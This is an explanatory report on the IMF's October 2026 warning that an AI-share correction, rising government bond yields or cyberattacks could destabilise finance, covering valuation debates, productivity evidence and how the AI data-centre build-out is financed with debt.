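# The IMF's October 2026 warning that the AI investment boom could cause financial instability

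## What did the IMF warn about in October 2026?

In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned that a fall in the prices of assets tied to artificial intelligence (AI), a sharp rise in government bond yields, or cyberattacks could disrupt the world's financial system in the near term. The IMF is a lending organisation of 191 countries that works to promote economic growth and financial stability and to reduce poverty, according to the Associated Press in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Financial stability means that banks, funds and markets can keep lending, paying and trading through a shock.

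The IMF published the warning on 13 October in its Global Financial Stability Report (GFSR), a twice-yearly assessment of dangers to the world's financial system. On the same day it published the World Economic Outlook (WEO), a twice-yearly forecast of growth and inflation. The GFSR examines what the economic problems in the WEO could mean for banks, investors and markets.

The warning is the judgment of IMF economists, who write both reports. The Executive Directors, who represent member countries at the IMF, discuss the drafts and comment on them, and they discussed the October WEO on 28 September. But the views are those of the staff and not necessarily those of the Directors or their national authorities, according to the notice at the front of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). The April 2026 edition of the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2026) has the same notice.

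The IMF planned to release its *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026) in stages, according to the report's web page. A chapter on hedge funds, which are investment pools that often trade with borrowed money, was due on 6 October. A chapter on tokenization, which means recording ownership of shares or bonds as digital tokens, was due on 8 October. The opening chapter, "Beneath the Resilience: Rising Risks, Unresolved Vulnerabilities", was due on 13 October with the full report.

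### The economy in October 2026

The 13 October release came during the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank, which finances development in poorer countries. The meetings ran from 12 to 18 October in Bangkok and brought together finance ministers, central bank governors and other officials.

War in the Middle East dominated the economic news. It had disrupted oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow sea passage out of the Persian Gulf, and oil cost more than $100 a barrel, as Lawder reported for Reuters in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). IMF staff based their forecast on an average oil price of $95.74 a barrel in 2026, nearly 41% more than the year before, and $87.39 in 2027. They expected global inflation of 4.7% in 2026 and 4.1% in 2027.

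High energy prices usually slow growth, and IMF staff expected growth to fall from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.1% in 2026, before rising to 3.4% in 2027. The 2026 forecast was still slightly higher than the 3.0% they had predicted in July. Lawder attributes the increase largely to investment in AI infrastructure, which raised the forecasts for rich countries that are building AI systems and, more strongly, for countries that supply the hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand.

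Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, told the meetings on 16 October that the world economy is caught between "two big opposing forces", the energy shock and AI-led investment, as Xinhua reported in *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026). She pointed out that a year earlier the IMF had also projected 3.1% growth for 2026. However, that growth now comes from far fewer countries. In the October WEO, IMF staff counted 32 countries that together produce 95% of global growth, down from 54 in April.

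If AI spending is keeping an energy shock from dragging growth down further, a sudden drop in that spending would hurt more than it would in a calmer year. The staff did not forecast such a drop. For their figures, they assumed that the boom in AI demand will cool gradually and that shipments through Hormuz will resume by March 2027. They treat a correction, a rougher event in which asset prices fall markedly after a long rise, as a risk to the outlook.

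### The three risks

IMF staff write in the GFSR of "three salient risks ahead". The English wording of this phrase comes from *IMF report details a financial system with rising risks and vulnerabilities* (2026), published by the World Socialist Web Site, a socialist outlet hostile to the IMF. Two IMF officials, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), give a fuller account in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, posted on the IMF's blog on the day of the release.

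Vamvakidis and Wu begin with what they call an AI-driven market correction. The price of a share, a slice of ownership in a company, depends on what buyers think the company will earn in the years ahead. It can fall steeply while the company is still making money if buyers lower their expectations. Vamvakidis and Wu write that the world economy has been supported by investment in data centres and computer chips, and by exceptional earnings growth at the companies behind the AI boom. If that investment and those profits falter, investors may have to give up their optimistic expectations, and share prices across the AI industry could drop.

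The next danger is a further, abrupt rise in the yields on sovereign bonds, which are loans to governments that investors can sell to one another. A bond's yield is the yearly return it gives at its current price, so the yield rises when the price falls. Leaving aside the repayment at the end, a bond that pays 5 a year yields 5% to someone who buys it for 100 and 6.25% to someone who buys it for 80. When yields rise, new borrowing costs governments more, and existing bonds lose value. Yields had already climbed before the Bangkok meetings, to their highest in more than two decades according to the World Socialist Web Site. Vamvakidis and Wu attribute the rise to inflation from higher energy prices, worry about government finances and, in some countries, stronger growth than investors had expected, which is a benign cause. They also allow that yields may simply be returning towards their levels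 before the 2008 financial crisis.

The remaining risk is cyberattacks. Finance now runs on connected computer systems, and an attack could stop payments or trading, or cut people off from their deposits. Attackers could target banks, but Vamvakidis and Wu also mention payment systems, cloud providers and software platforms, any of which may serve many financial firms at once. The most advanced AI models could speed up both attacks and defences.

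The staff reportedly chose these risks based on how likely each is to cause a shock and how severely it would affect markets. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from a summary that the Chinese finance portal 金融界 labels as AI-generated, *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026). If the summary is right, a fairly unlikely shock could be on the list because the damage would be great.

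### What officials added in Bangkok

The GFSR lists the three risks, and officials repeated them in person. Athanasios Vamvakidis, a deputy director of the IMF's Monetary and Capital Markets Department who co-wrote the blog post, said an AI-related fall in stock markets was just one of the risks, alongside bond yields and cyberthreats, the Associated Press reported from Bangkok.

On 12 October Georgieva called AI's effect on employment "a slow moving tsunami, but a tsunami nonetheless". She said AI will affect around 40% of jobs worldwide, including jobs it improves as well as jobs it downgrades or eliminates. This is a separate concern, about workers more than about banks and markets. On 16 October she spoke of a "heavy load of public debt" that makes it harder for governments to manoeuvre. Public debt bears directly on the bond risk in the GFSR. The next day, summing up the week, she named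 AI as both a reason for optimism and "a source of worry", according to Hürriyet Daily News in *IMF chief says has 'optimism' and 'worry' after Bangkok annual meetings*.

IMF officials also warned about AI trading systems that react alike and about fraud that uses AI. Neither is one of the GFSR's three headline risks, but fraud is clearly related to cyberattacks, and trading systems that all sell together could worsen any fall in prices.

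### Triggers and amplifiers

IMF staff say that the three risks do not necessarily threaten financial stability by themselves. They could damage the financial system as a whole "if they are amplified by underlying vulnerabilities", according to the GFSR, as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site. This would then hurt the wider economy by making it harder for companies and households to get credit, as 耿 and 刘 explain for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (2026).

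The condition depends on the difference between triggers and amplifiers. A trigger starts a fall in prices, and an amplifier makes the fall larger or spreads it to people who had nothing to do with the original problem. The staff treat the three risks as triggers because they could set off a sharp tightening of financial conditions, reports 葛 of the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *IMF发布《全球金融稳定报告》* (2026). Conditions tighten when borrowing becomes more expensive or harder to arrange. The amplifiers are existing weaknesses that may do no visible harm for years.

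Leverage, which means using borrowed money to buy more assets than one's own funds would cover, is the simplest example of an amplifier. Suppose an investor puts 100 of their own money and 100 of borrowed money into AI shares, and the shares then fall by 20%. The holding is now worth 160, but the investor still owes 100, so they have 60 left and have lost 40% of their own money. Someone who had bought 100 of shares without borrowing would have lost 20 and could wait for the price to recover.

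The investor with the loan may have to sell, whatever they think the shares are worth. The fall in price raises their debt from 50% to 62.5% of the value of the shares. If the lender requires them to return to 50%, they have to sell shares worth 40 and repay 40 of the loan, which leaves shares worth 120 and a debt of 60. When many investors are in the same position, their sales push the price down again, which forces more selling.

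How far the damage spreads depends on who holds the shares and who lent the money. Many nonbanks (financial firms such as hedge funds, pension funds, insurers and private lenders) borrow from banks, so losses at one can become losses at the other. Tobias Adrian, who headed the IMF's Monetary and Capital Markets Department, described this risk in an October 2025 interview with Nicolaci da Costa, *IMF's Adrian Sees Risks From Frothy Stocks*. He said that a fall in share prices "in itself is probably not a financial stability concern", but that it could force some nonbanks to sell, and that the trouble could then reach the banks.

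Vamvakidis and Wu identify factors that could amplify each of the three risks. For AI, they point to investors who have borrowed to buy AI shares, growing debts at hyperscalers (the few companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon, that run the largest data centres), and circular deals, in which a supplier funds an AI company that commits to buy the supplier's products. In the bond market, they point to traders using borrowed money and to central banks cutting their bond holdings, which leaves the market more dependent on price-sensitive buyers. Connections between firms could amplify a cyberattack, since a fault at one provider can reach all of its customers.

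Some of the weaknesses could worsen any shock. Pension funds and insurers have put more money into assets that are hard to sell quickly, and they rely more on the same asset managers, so they may try to sell at the same time. Governments are less able to rescue the economy than in past crises because they already owe a great deal and borrowing has become expensive.

The IMF wording quoted by the World Socialist Web Site is conditional. The phrase "if they are amplified" leaves open the possibility that share prices fall and investors lose money while banks go on lending as before. This wording does not support the outlet's inference that the IMF considers another financial crisis certain, with only the timing and cause in doubt. The outlet's observation that the IMF lists many vulnerabilities is better supported.

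## Do AI profits and productivity justify today's share prices?

IMF staff fear that investors may have to lower their hopes for AI companies. How far share prices would then fall depends on how much growth investors have already paid for. A simple formula gives a rough idea:

price ÷ earnings = 1 ÷ (r − g)

Earnings are a company's expected profits over the coming year, r is the yearly return that investors require for holding the share, and g is the yearly rate at which they expect earnings to grow. Analysts call the left-hand side the price-to-earnings ratio, or the multiple. The formula assumes that the company pays out all its earnings to shareholders and that earnings grow at the same rate forever.

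Suppose investors require a return of 8% and expect growth of 5%. The multiple is 1 ÷ (0.08 − 0.05), or about 33, so a share that earns 3 a year costs 100. The buyer receives 3% of the price in the first year, and both the payment and the share's value grow by 5% a year, so the total return is 8% a year.

If investors then decide that growth will be only 4%, the multiple falls to 1 ÷ 0.04, or 25, and the price falls by 25%, from 100 to 75, even though the company still earns 3. If the company announced on the same day that it would earn 3.30, the price would still drop to 82.50. A one-point cut in expected growth lowers the price more when expected growth is higher. A cut from 6% to 5% lowers the price by a third, while a cut from 3% to 2% lowers it by a sixth.

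AI companies do not fit the formula exactly. No company can outgrow the world economy forever, so AI companies' shareholders are counting on some years of very fast growth followed by a slowdown. The return that investors require also changes, partly with interest rates. But the share price still depends heavily on profits years away.

### How expensive are the shares?

The answer depends on the measure. The cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio (CAPE) compares share prices with average earnings over the previous ten years, after inflation. By this measure, US shares are close to the most expensive they have ever been, as European Central Bank (ECB) economists Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues point out in *The AI boom* (2026).

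Goldman Sachs's chief US equity strategist prefers to compare share prices with the earnings analysts expect over the next twelve months. The strategist wrote in a June 2026 FT中文网 column, *Earnings, not valuations, are fuelling the US stock market*, that the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, had risen by roughly 10% since the start of the year, while analysts had raised their earnings forecasts by 15%. Shares had therefore become slightly cheaper, going from 22 times expected earnings to 21.

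A hypothetical company earned $1 per share in each of eight years, then $2, then $4, and analysts expect it to earn $5 next year. Its shares cost $100 each, which is 71 times its average earnings over those ten years but only 20 times its expected earnings. If the profits last, the higher ratio exaggerates how expensive the shares are, but if they fall back to $2 per share, the buyer has paid 50 times earnings. The two ratios differ most when profits have just jumped, as they have at AI companies.

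Nvidia, the biggest seller of AI chips, reported net income of about $120 billion on revenue of about $216 billion for the financial year that ended in January 2026. Alphabet, a hyperscaler, reported net income of about $132 billion for 2025. According to the AI-generated summary from 金融界, the October GFSR found that profits at the companies at the centre of the AI industry had so far eased the pressure on valuations. IMF officials had made the same point publicly in June.

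A few companies also make up an unusually large part of the market. The "Magnificent Seven" (Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Tesla) grew from 20% of the S&P 500's value at the end of 2022 to over 35% at the end of 2025, according to the research arm of the Spanish bank CaixaBank. The seven largest companies accounted for 17.5% at the height of the dot-com bubble, the boom in internet shares that collapsed in 2000.

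IMF staff track market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, according to City AM's *Should we be worried about AI market concentration?*, which covers an earlier GFSR. The index is calculated by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. A market of 100 equal companies scores 100. If one company grows to 10% and 90 others have 1% each, the score rises to 190. In that earlier GFSR, IMF staff put the information technology sector at 35% of the S&P 500, similar to its weight during the dot-com bubble.

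Higher earnings account for part, but not all, of the higher market value of the ten largest companies in the S&P 500. *Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from David Kelly, a strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, showing that these companies had more than 41% of the index's market value and 33% of its earnings. Investors were therefore paying about 1.4 times as much for a dollar of earnings at those ten companies as at the other 490. Eight of the ten are essentially technology companies. If all ten lost a quarter of their value and no other share moved, the index would fall by about 10%.

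### Adrian's case against a bubble

Adrian (2026) argued in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* that the market did not yet look like a classic bubble. He gave the speech on 30 June at the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, while he was still at the IMF.

Adrian said that valuation pressures in the S&P 500 had reached around the 95th percentile earlier in the year, higher than in about 95% of past readings, but had since moved closer to the 80th. Part of the decline came from lower share prices, which the April GFSR says fell globally after late February as energy prices jumped. The rest came from profits, which kept beating forecasts. Adrian concluded that rising valuations alone could not explain the rise in share prices.

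He also pointed out that investors were still distinguishing between companies, whereas in a bubble he would expect prices to rise indiscriminately across the sector. Shares in some chip makers did very well, while those in parts of the software industry fell sharply, partly because AI may disrupt their business. Salesforce and ServiceNow, which sell software to businesses, each lost about 30% of their value in the first three months of the year, according to Fortune (2026).

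The split between chips and software is weaker evidence than Adrian's figures on profits. An investor who is far too optimistic about AI would also buy chip makers and sell software companies, since both trades follow from the belief that AI will soon do much of the work people now do with software. Investors in the late 1990s also bid up internet shares while neglecting older industries.

The evidence on profits is stronger. Companies in the S&P 500 reported earnings per share 18% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before, excluding some one-off gains, the Goldman strategist wrote in FT中文网. Earnings at the typical company outside the technology giants grew 14%. Shares in chip makers, power suppliers and other companies that equip data centres had gained 33% since January, but forecasts of their earnings had risen by 30%, so their price-to-earnings multiples had barely changed.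 The strategist contrasted this with the late 1990s, when investors paid rising multiples for profits they expected far in the future.

But AI investment itself produces many of these profits. The strategist estimates that data-centre construction should account for roughly half of S&P 500 earnings growth in 2026 and 2027. Accounting rules make the boost to profits large at first. Suppose a hyperscaler buys chips for 100 that cost the chip maker 40 to produce. The chip maker records a profit of 60 straight away. The hyperscaler spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chips, so with a five-year life it deducts only 20 from this year's profit. The purchase therefore raises the two companies' combined profit by 40 this year, although no customer has yet paid for AI services that run on the chips.

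This is legitimate accounting, and the profit is real for the chip maker. That profit will last only if the hyperscaler keeps buying, and the hyperscaler still has to earn back the 80 it has not yet deducted. Adrian said the main issue is whether the profitability behind the valuations will last.

### The case that investors are too optimistic

Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, sees the profit forecasts themselves as the sign of a bubble. Lichtenberg reports that since 1985 analysts have on average predicted earnings growth of about 13% a year for S&P 500 companies, but actual growth has averaged about 7%. By June 2026 the forecast for long-term growth had reached 20.2%, above the high of 18.6% in 2000. Lamont draws on research by the economists Bordalo, Gennaioli, La Porta and Shleifer, who found that investors tend to project good recent earnings too far into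 the future.

Profits of 100 would grow to about 251 after five years at 20.2% a year, but only to about 140 at the historical rate of 7%.

Share prices do not necessarily reflect the full 20.2% growth that analysts forecast. Investors who require an 8% return and expect growth to settle at 3% after five years would pay about 35 times next year's earnings if they believed the analysts. If they expected 7% growth for the five years, they would pay about 23 times, still more than the 21 times that investors were actually paying in June. This rough calculation suggests that investors in the market as a whole had already disregarded much of the analysts' optimism. But it is generous, because it assumes companies can pay out all their profits and still grow. It also takes next year's earnings as given. If the building boom has inflated those earnings, a multiple of 21 makes shares look cheaper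 than they are. Higgins, an analyst whom Fortune interviewed in March, was similarly concerned that technology companies' soaring earnings might hide a rarer kind of bubble.

Central bankers have mostly compared the boom with earlier ones. A report by the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, said that the scale and pace of AI investment, and the hopes of large productivity gains, "bear resemblance" to precedents such as the 1920s and the dot-com boom, as quoted in The Star's *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026). In September the European Central Bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, said that investors had not seen such high price-to-earnings ratios for a long time, if ever, as reported in 金融界's *欧洲央行副行长拉响“泡沫警报”* (2026). He accepted that the valuations might eventually prove justified. By mid-November he was warning that they were becoming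 harder to justify, according to The Brussels Times' *European Central Bank warns rush toward AI could prove costly for investors* (2026).

Beltratti and Bezzecchi (2026), in *AI, the market, and the value of possible worlds*, object that comparing today's multiples with those of the dot-com years oversimplifies. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid, but they can gain many times that. When a new technology makes very good outcomes possible, a high price can therefore be reasonable even if most outcomes are poor. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of being worth 1,000 and a 90% chance of being worth 20. Its expected value is 118, although it will most likely be worth only 20.

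Even if that defence of high prices is right, a price that depends on a small chance of enormous success can fall a long way on modest news. If the chance of the best outcome slips from 10% to 8%, the average falls to about 98, a loss of 17%, without anyone having behaved irrationally.

### Has the spending paid off?

The five largest hyperscalers' capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power supply) will reach $755 billion in 2026, 83% more than in 2025, according to the analysts' forecasts in the Goldman column. Kelly's figure is $739 billion, up from $416 billion in 2025. Both figures cover everything these companies build, including some things unrelated to AI, but leave out smaller builders.

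Revenue from customers who use AI was far smaller in 2025. OpenAI's revenue was running at just over $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. Other developers and the hyperscalers' own cloud services also earn money from AI, so this is only part of the total. A direct comparison is also somewhat unfair, because a data centre brings in revenue for years after the company has paid for it.

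A fairer test is how much the new equipment must earn over its life. If it lasts five years and investors want a return of 10% a year, spending of $755 billion would have to bring in about $199 billion a year after electricity, staff and other running costs. That figure rises to about $304 billion if the equipment is obsolete after three years, and falls to about $89 billion if the equipment lasts 20. Spending in 2027 will have to earn its own return on top of that.

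Economists disagree about which of these lifetimes is realistic. Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, writes in *AI and Financial Stability* (2026) of data centres with a useful life of 20 years, and he expects demand for computing power to grow until it exceeds supply. Adrian warned in Sintra that chips and data centres may become obsolete relatively quickly. Buildings and power lines can plausibly last for decades, but chips lose value whenever a better generation arrives, and replacing them requires another large investment.

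James Covello, who heads equity research at Goldman Sachs, estimated in 2024 that it would take 18 months to two years to see whether the returns would match the spending. In June 2026 he said that this period had passed and that the industry had moved further from making money on its investments, Lichtenberg reports. His colleague George Lee is more optimistic about the long term, but he expects the world to eventually spend $7 trillion to $8 trillion on AI infrastructure. He thinks AI companies could not recover that sum just by taking profits from existing businesses, so AI would have to create a good deal of new economic activity.

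Some of today's revenue may also depend on low prices. Benjamin Horne, a software engineer and blogger, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic sell computing power at steep discounts to win customers, and that much of the demand would vanish at full price. This is his opinion rather than a measurement, but if he is even partly right, fast revenue growth is weak evidence of future profit.

### Does AI make workers more productive?

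Customers will keep paying for AI if it saves them more than it costs. Investment on the current scale will pay off only if productivity gains keep up with it. The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (January 2026) estimated that AI could raise global output by 0.3% that year if it began to deliver the promised productivity gains. It also warned that disappointing productivity would deepen the economic losses from a fall in AI shares.

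Researchers have measured clear productivity gains in some jobs. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had it with those who did not yet. The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average, and less experienced agents gained the most.

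Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, got the opposite result with expert programmers. In early 2025, they gave 16 developers a total of 246 real tasks on software projects the developers knew well, and randomly decided whether each task allowed AI tools. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards still believed they had been 20% faster. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason to distrust surveys in which workers estimate their own gains.

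Productivity gains on a single task also don't always show up in a company's accounts. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations with official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average, but the effect on their earnings and recorded hours was close to zero. The data ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

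*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov et al., 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about their own companies. Around 70% of the companies used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

All four studies describe older systems than those on sale in late 2026. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The slowdown that Becker and colleagues measured may therefore have little bearing on programming today. The Danish and executive surveys matter more to shareholders because they show how slowly a capable tool can change a whole company's output. Staff have to learn to use it, managers have to reorganise the work, and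 someone has to check the results.

Slok writes that even if AI exceeds expectations, the wider economy might need a decade or more to adjust, judging by earlier general-purpose technologies. Electric power and the internet were useful long before most companies had reorganized around them. A delay matters to investors almost as much as a failure, because chips bought in 2026 may be obsolete by the time the gains arrive.

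### Why useful AI could still disappoint shareholders

Even large productivity gains may not become profits for the companies that sell AI. Suppose an AI company provides a service at a cost of 60 and sells it for 100, for a profit of 40. If a rival offers an equally good service and competition pushes the price down to 70, the profit on each sale falls to 10. Even if the lower price doubles the number of sales, the company's total profit is half what it was. Its customers are much better off, and the economy may be more productive than ever.

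Adrian said in Sintra that companies may struggle to charge for their models when customers can use open-source ones instead, and that competition among the leading developers may erode profits at some of them. Horne expects the problem to be worst for everyday uses, such as summarising articles and rewriting emails, which do not need the most advanced models.

The internet is a precedent for the AI boom. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, noted at the same forum that it eventually exceeded expectations but still produced the dot-com bubble, according to ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount*.

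Andersson and colleagues explain how a new technology's success can itself bring share prices down. When few companies use the technology, investors who also own many other shares lose little if it fails. Once the whole economy relies on it, a failure would hurt almost every share they own, so they require a higher return for the risk. If this raises r in the formula from 8% to 9% while expected growth stays at 5%, the multiple drops from 33 to 25, just as it did when growth disappointed. Expected growth would have to rise to 6% to keep the multiple at 33.

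The ECB economists conclude that a correction is likely at some point, whether or not today's prices are rational. They add that nobody can know when, and that prices may first rise so far that they stay above today's level even after a fall. This makes their conclusion less useful to investors than it sounds, and a fall in any particular year would neither confirm nor refute it.

### What could set off a correction?

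Slok lists competition, government regulation and evidence of slower adoption as reasons why investors might reassess AI companies. The Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5% on 5 June 2026 for different reasons. According to Lichtenberg, a strong jobs report had raised fears of higher interest rates, and the chip maker Broadcom had given a weak forecast.

On 14 September the main index of US semiconductor shares fell by 5.86%, its largest daily loss since 1 July. Anthropic and OpenAI had been calling for the whole industry to slow AI development, which brought them into conflict with the Trump administration. 金融界 reported that the calls had already led investors to sell technology shares and to doubt that data centre construction could continue at the same pace. Bond yields also jumped on 14 September, so the calls may explain only part of the fall.

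Neither fall ended the boom, but the second shows that investors pay close attention to the pace of construction. They have good reason to, because chip makers depend on orders from a few hyperscalers, whose spending analysts expected to grow by 83% in 2026. If those companies spent the same amount in 2027 as in 2026, chip makers' sales to them would stop growing. A hyperscaler might keep its spending flat because, for example, its existing data centres had become more efficient. Its profits might even improve, but investors in chip makers would have to lower the growth rate they had used to value the shares.

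## How much of the AI build-out is paid for with debt?

Chip makers' sales depend on what hyperscalers spend, and hyperscalers are borrowing a growing share of that money. Nobody has a complete count of AI debt, but a July 2025 forecast by the investment bank Morgan Stanley, used in the IMF's April 2026 GFSR, gives a rough breakdown. Morgan Stanley expected data centres to cost $2.9 trillion through 2028. Hyperscalers would pay just under half of that, $1.4 trillion, from their own cash. Borrowing would cover about 40%: $800 billion in private loans, $200 billion in company bonds and $150 billion in securities backed by data centres. Other investors, such as private equity and venture capital funds, would supply the remaining $350 billion.

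Companies have since borrowed much faster than Morgan Stanley forecast. The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) counted more than $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing in 2026 by October, up from $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Yicai. Technology companies with investment-grade ratings, which agencies give to borrowers they judge unlikely to default, issued most of it. So in ten months they borrowed more than the $200 billion that Morgan Stanley had expected from company bonds through 2028.

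The $680 billion in borrowing is about 90% of the $755 billion that analysts expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend in 2026. Debt's share of the build-out can't be read from that ratio, because the borrowers include many other companies and some raise money well before they spend it. The share is probably above 40% by now, but these figures aren't enough to tell how far above.

### From profits to borrowing

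Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after running costs and capital spending. Suppose a hyperscaler has 100 after running costs and spends 60 on data centres, which leaves 40 for shareholders or savings. The next year, its cash after running costs grows by 20% to 120, and it raises capital spending by 83%, the increase analysts expected of the largest hyperscalers in 2026. It now spends 110 and has 10 left. After a second year at the same growth rates, it would be 57 short and would have to borrow, use up savings or build less, even though its cash after running costs had grown by 44% in two years.

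In April 2026, IMF staff wrote that hyperscalers' earnings had kept pace with their capital spending and that their free cash flow was still high. By October, the staff found that free cash flow was falling fast, making debt increasingly necessary, according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026). Hyperscalers' share of new investment-grade bonds worldwide has risen from less than 1% in 2024 to 10% now.

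The increase began in 2025, when the five largest US hyperscalers issued over $100 billion of bonds, more than three times their average for the previous five years (Eufinger and Sakasai 2026, for the IESE business school). According to the Fed, borrowing for advanced computing made up about 31% of investment-grade bond issuance in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. This share is higher than the IMF's, but the Fed uses a smaller total, which leaves out bonds issued by banks and other financial firms, and it includes AI-related borrowers other than hyperscalers.

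Bond issuance could stay high for years. Nine hyperscalers have projected capital spending of $4.1 trillion from 2026 to 2030, according to a report summarised by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. If they funded half of that with bonds, they would issue about $410 billion a year, equal to 15% of what non-financial companies worldwide have issued in an average year.

### Bonds and private loans

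If demand for AI disappoints, who loses money depends on how a company borrowed. A hyperscaler that issues an ordinary bond owes the money whether or not its data centres earn anything. Its shareholders take the first loss, because the company has to pay the interest out of its profits from advertising, software or online shopping.

Bondholders go unpaid only if the whole company defaults, but their bonds can lose value long before that if investors demand a higher yield for the risk.

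Private credit is lending by funds directly to companies, outside banks and public bond markets. If a borrower defaults, the fund's investors, who often include insurers and pension funds, bear the loss. Banks that lent to the fund may lose money too. The loans rarely change hands, so investors may not find out for a while that a loan has lost value.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) found in its June 2026 annual report that AI companies increasingly raise money through private credit funds, hedge funds and other nonbanks. Zhang Tao, the BIS's chief representative for Asia and the Pacific, said weaker oversight of these nonbanks could create blind spots (Wu 2026, *How AI boom exposes investors to risk*, South China Morning Post). In April, IMF staff described the average private credit fund's exposure to AI as modest but noted that total lending to the sector had grown rapidly.

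Some of these funds have also promised to lend more whenever the borrower asks. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that companies could ask for this money when credit becomes scarce, just as the funds run short of cash.

Banks also lend to the sector. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies involved in financing advanced computing, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). This broad measure covers private credit vehicles and data-centre developers, but also large technology firms and electricity companies. They would not all suffer equally if AI fell short of expectations.

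### Data centres that belong to someone else

A hyperscaler can also avoid borrowing in its own name, as the BIS describes in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*. A separate company owns the data centre and borrows to build it. The hyperscaler usually holds a minority stake and signs a long lease, and the separate company repays its lenders from the rent. Most of the debt therefore stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing".

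Meta used this method for Hyperion, a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80% of the joint venture behind it, which kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). The bonds were rated A+, comfortably investment grade, and yielded 6.58%.

Suppose such a company spends 100 on a data centre, with 20 from its owners and 80 from lenders. The hyperscaler leaves when its lease ends, and the site is then worth only 60. If the company still owes the full 80, the owners lose their 20 and the lenders lose another 20. But hyperscalers sometimes guarantee that a site will keep a certain value. If this one had guaranteed 80, it would have to pay the missing 20, and the lenders would lose nothing.

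While a lease runs, the hyperscaler generally has to pay rent even if it no longer needs the computing power, so its shareholders bear the loss. When the lease ends, the risk passes to the owner and its lenders. A long lease therefore protects lenders better than a short one, as long as the hyperscaler can keep paying.

Under US accounting rules, a lease appears on the tenant's balance sheet only once the tenant can start using the property, so a company that has promised years of rent for an unfinished data centre does not yet report that promise as debt. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the Fed found seven large technology companies had more than $3 trillion of purchase commitments, guarantees and leases signed but not yet started, and that these had grown faster than the companies' debt. EconoTimes puts the balance-sheet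 debt of seven technology companies at just over $800 billion in mid-2026.

The ECB estimated more than $4 trillion of such commitments, using a different method and a group of eight companies that included Anthropic. Its economists called payments promised to data-centre owners "debt-like in economic terms". However, neither the $3 trillion nor the $4 trillion total is all borrowed money, because much of it is for computing power, buildings and chips that the companies have yet to receive. The companies may earn enough from these to cover the payments. The commitments become dangerous if the companies no longer need what they agreed to buy.

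Lichtenberg compares these arrangements with the investment vehicles that Citigroup kept off its balance sheet before the 2008 financial crisis. In December 2007 the bank announced that it would take on $49 billion of their assets to prevent forced sales and cuts to the vehicles' credit ratings. The vehicles relied on short-term borrowing that they had to renew constantly, so trouble came suddenly. Data-centre leases, by contrast, run for years, and the ECB expects the hidden debt to appear on hyperscalers' balance sheets gradually if AI earnings disappoint.

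### Loans secured on chips

Companies can also borrow against the chips. If the borrower stops paying, the lender can take and sell the chips. Suppose a company borrows 70 against chips that cost 100, and stops paying when it still owes 50. If the chips then sell for 30, the lender loses 20.

Borrowers are most likely to fail when demand for AI computing is weak, which is also when used chips are hardest to sell. Several lenders might then be selling the same kind of chip at once, and each sale would reduce the value of the chips securing the other loans.

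The Fed found that chip makers often guarantee lenders a minimum resale value for the chips. If the chip maker in the example had guaranteed 50, it would have to pay the lender's loss of 20, probably while its own sales were falling. The Fed concluded that such arrangements may leave large technology companies far more exposed to a downturn than the debts on their balance sheets show. Many of these companies have also invested in the firms that buy the chips.

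Lenders can pass on some of the risk by bundling rents or loan payments into securities and selling them to investors. IMF staff counted $46 billion of securities linked to data centres since 2018. That is small compared with the bond market, but the April GFSR includes a projection that the total will reach $150 billion by 2028.

### Neoclouds and AI laboratories

If AI disappoints, a hyperscaler can pay its lenders with profits from its other businesses, but a neocloud, a smaller company that rents out AI computing power, usually has no comparable business. According to Stan, IMF staff wrote in the October GFSR that neoclouds and some other AI firms carry more debt and are less profitable than hyperscalers, which raises the possibility of "weak links".

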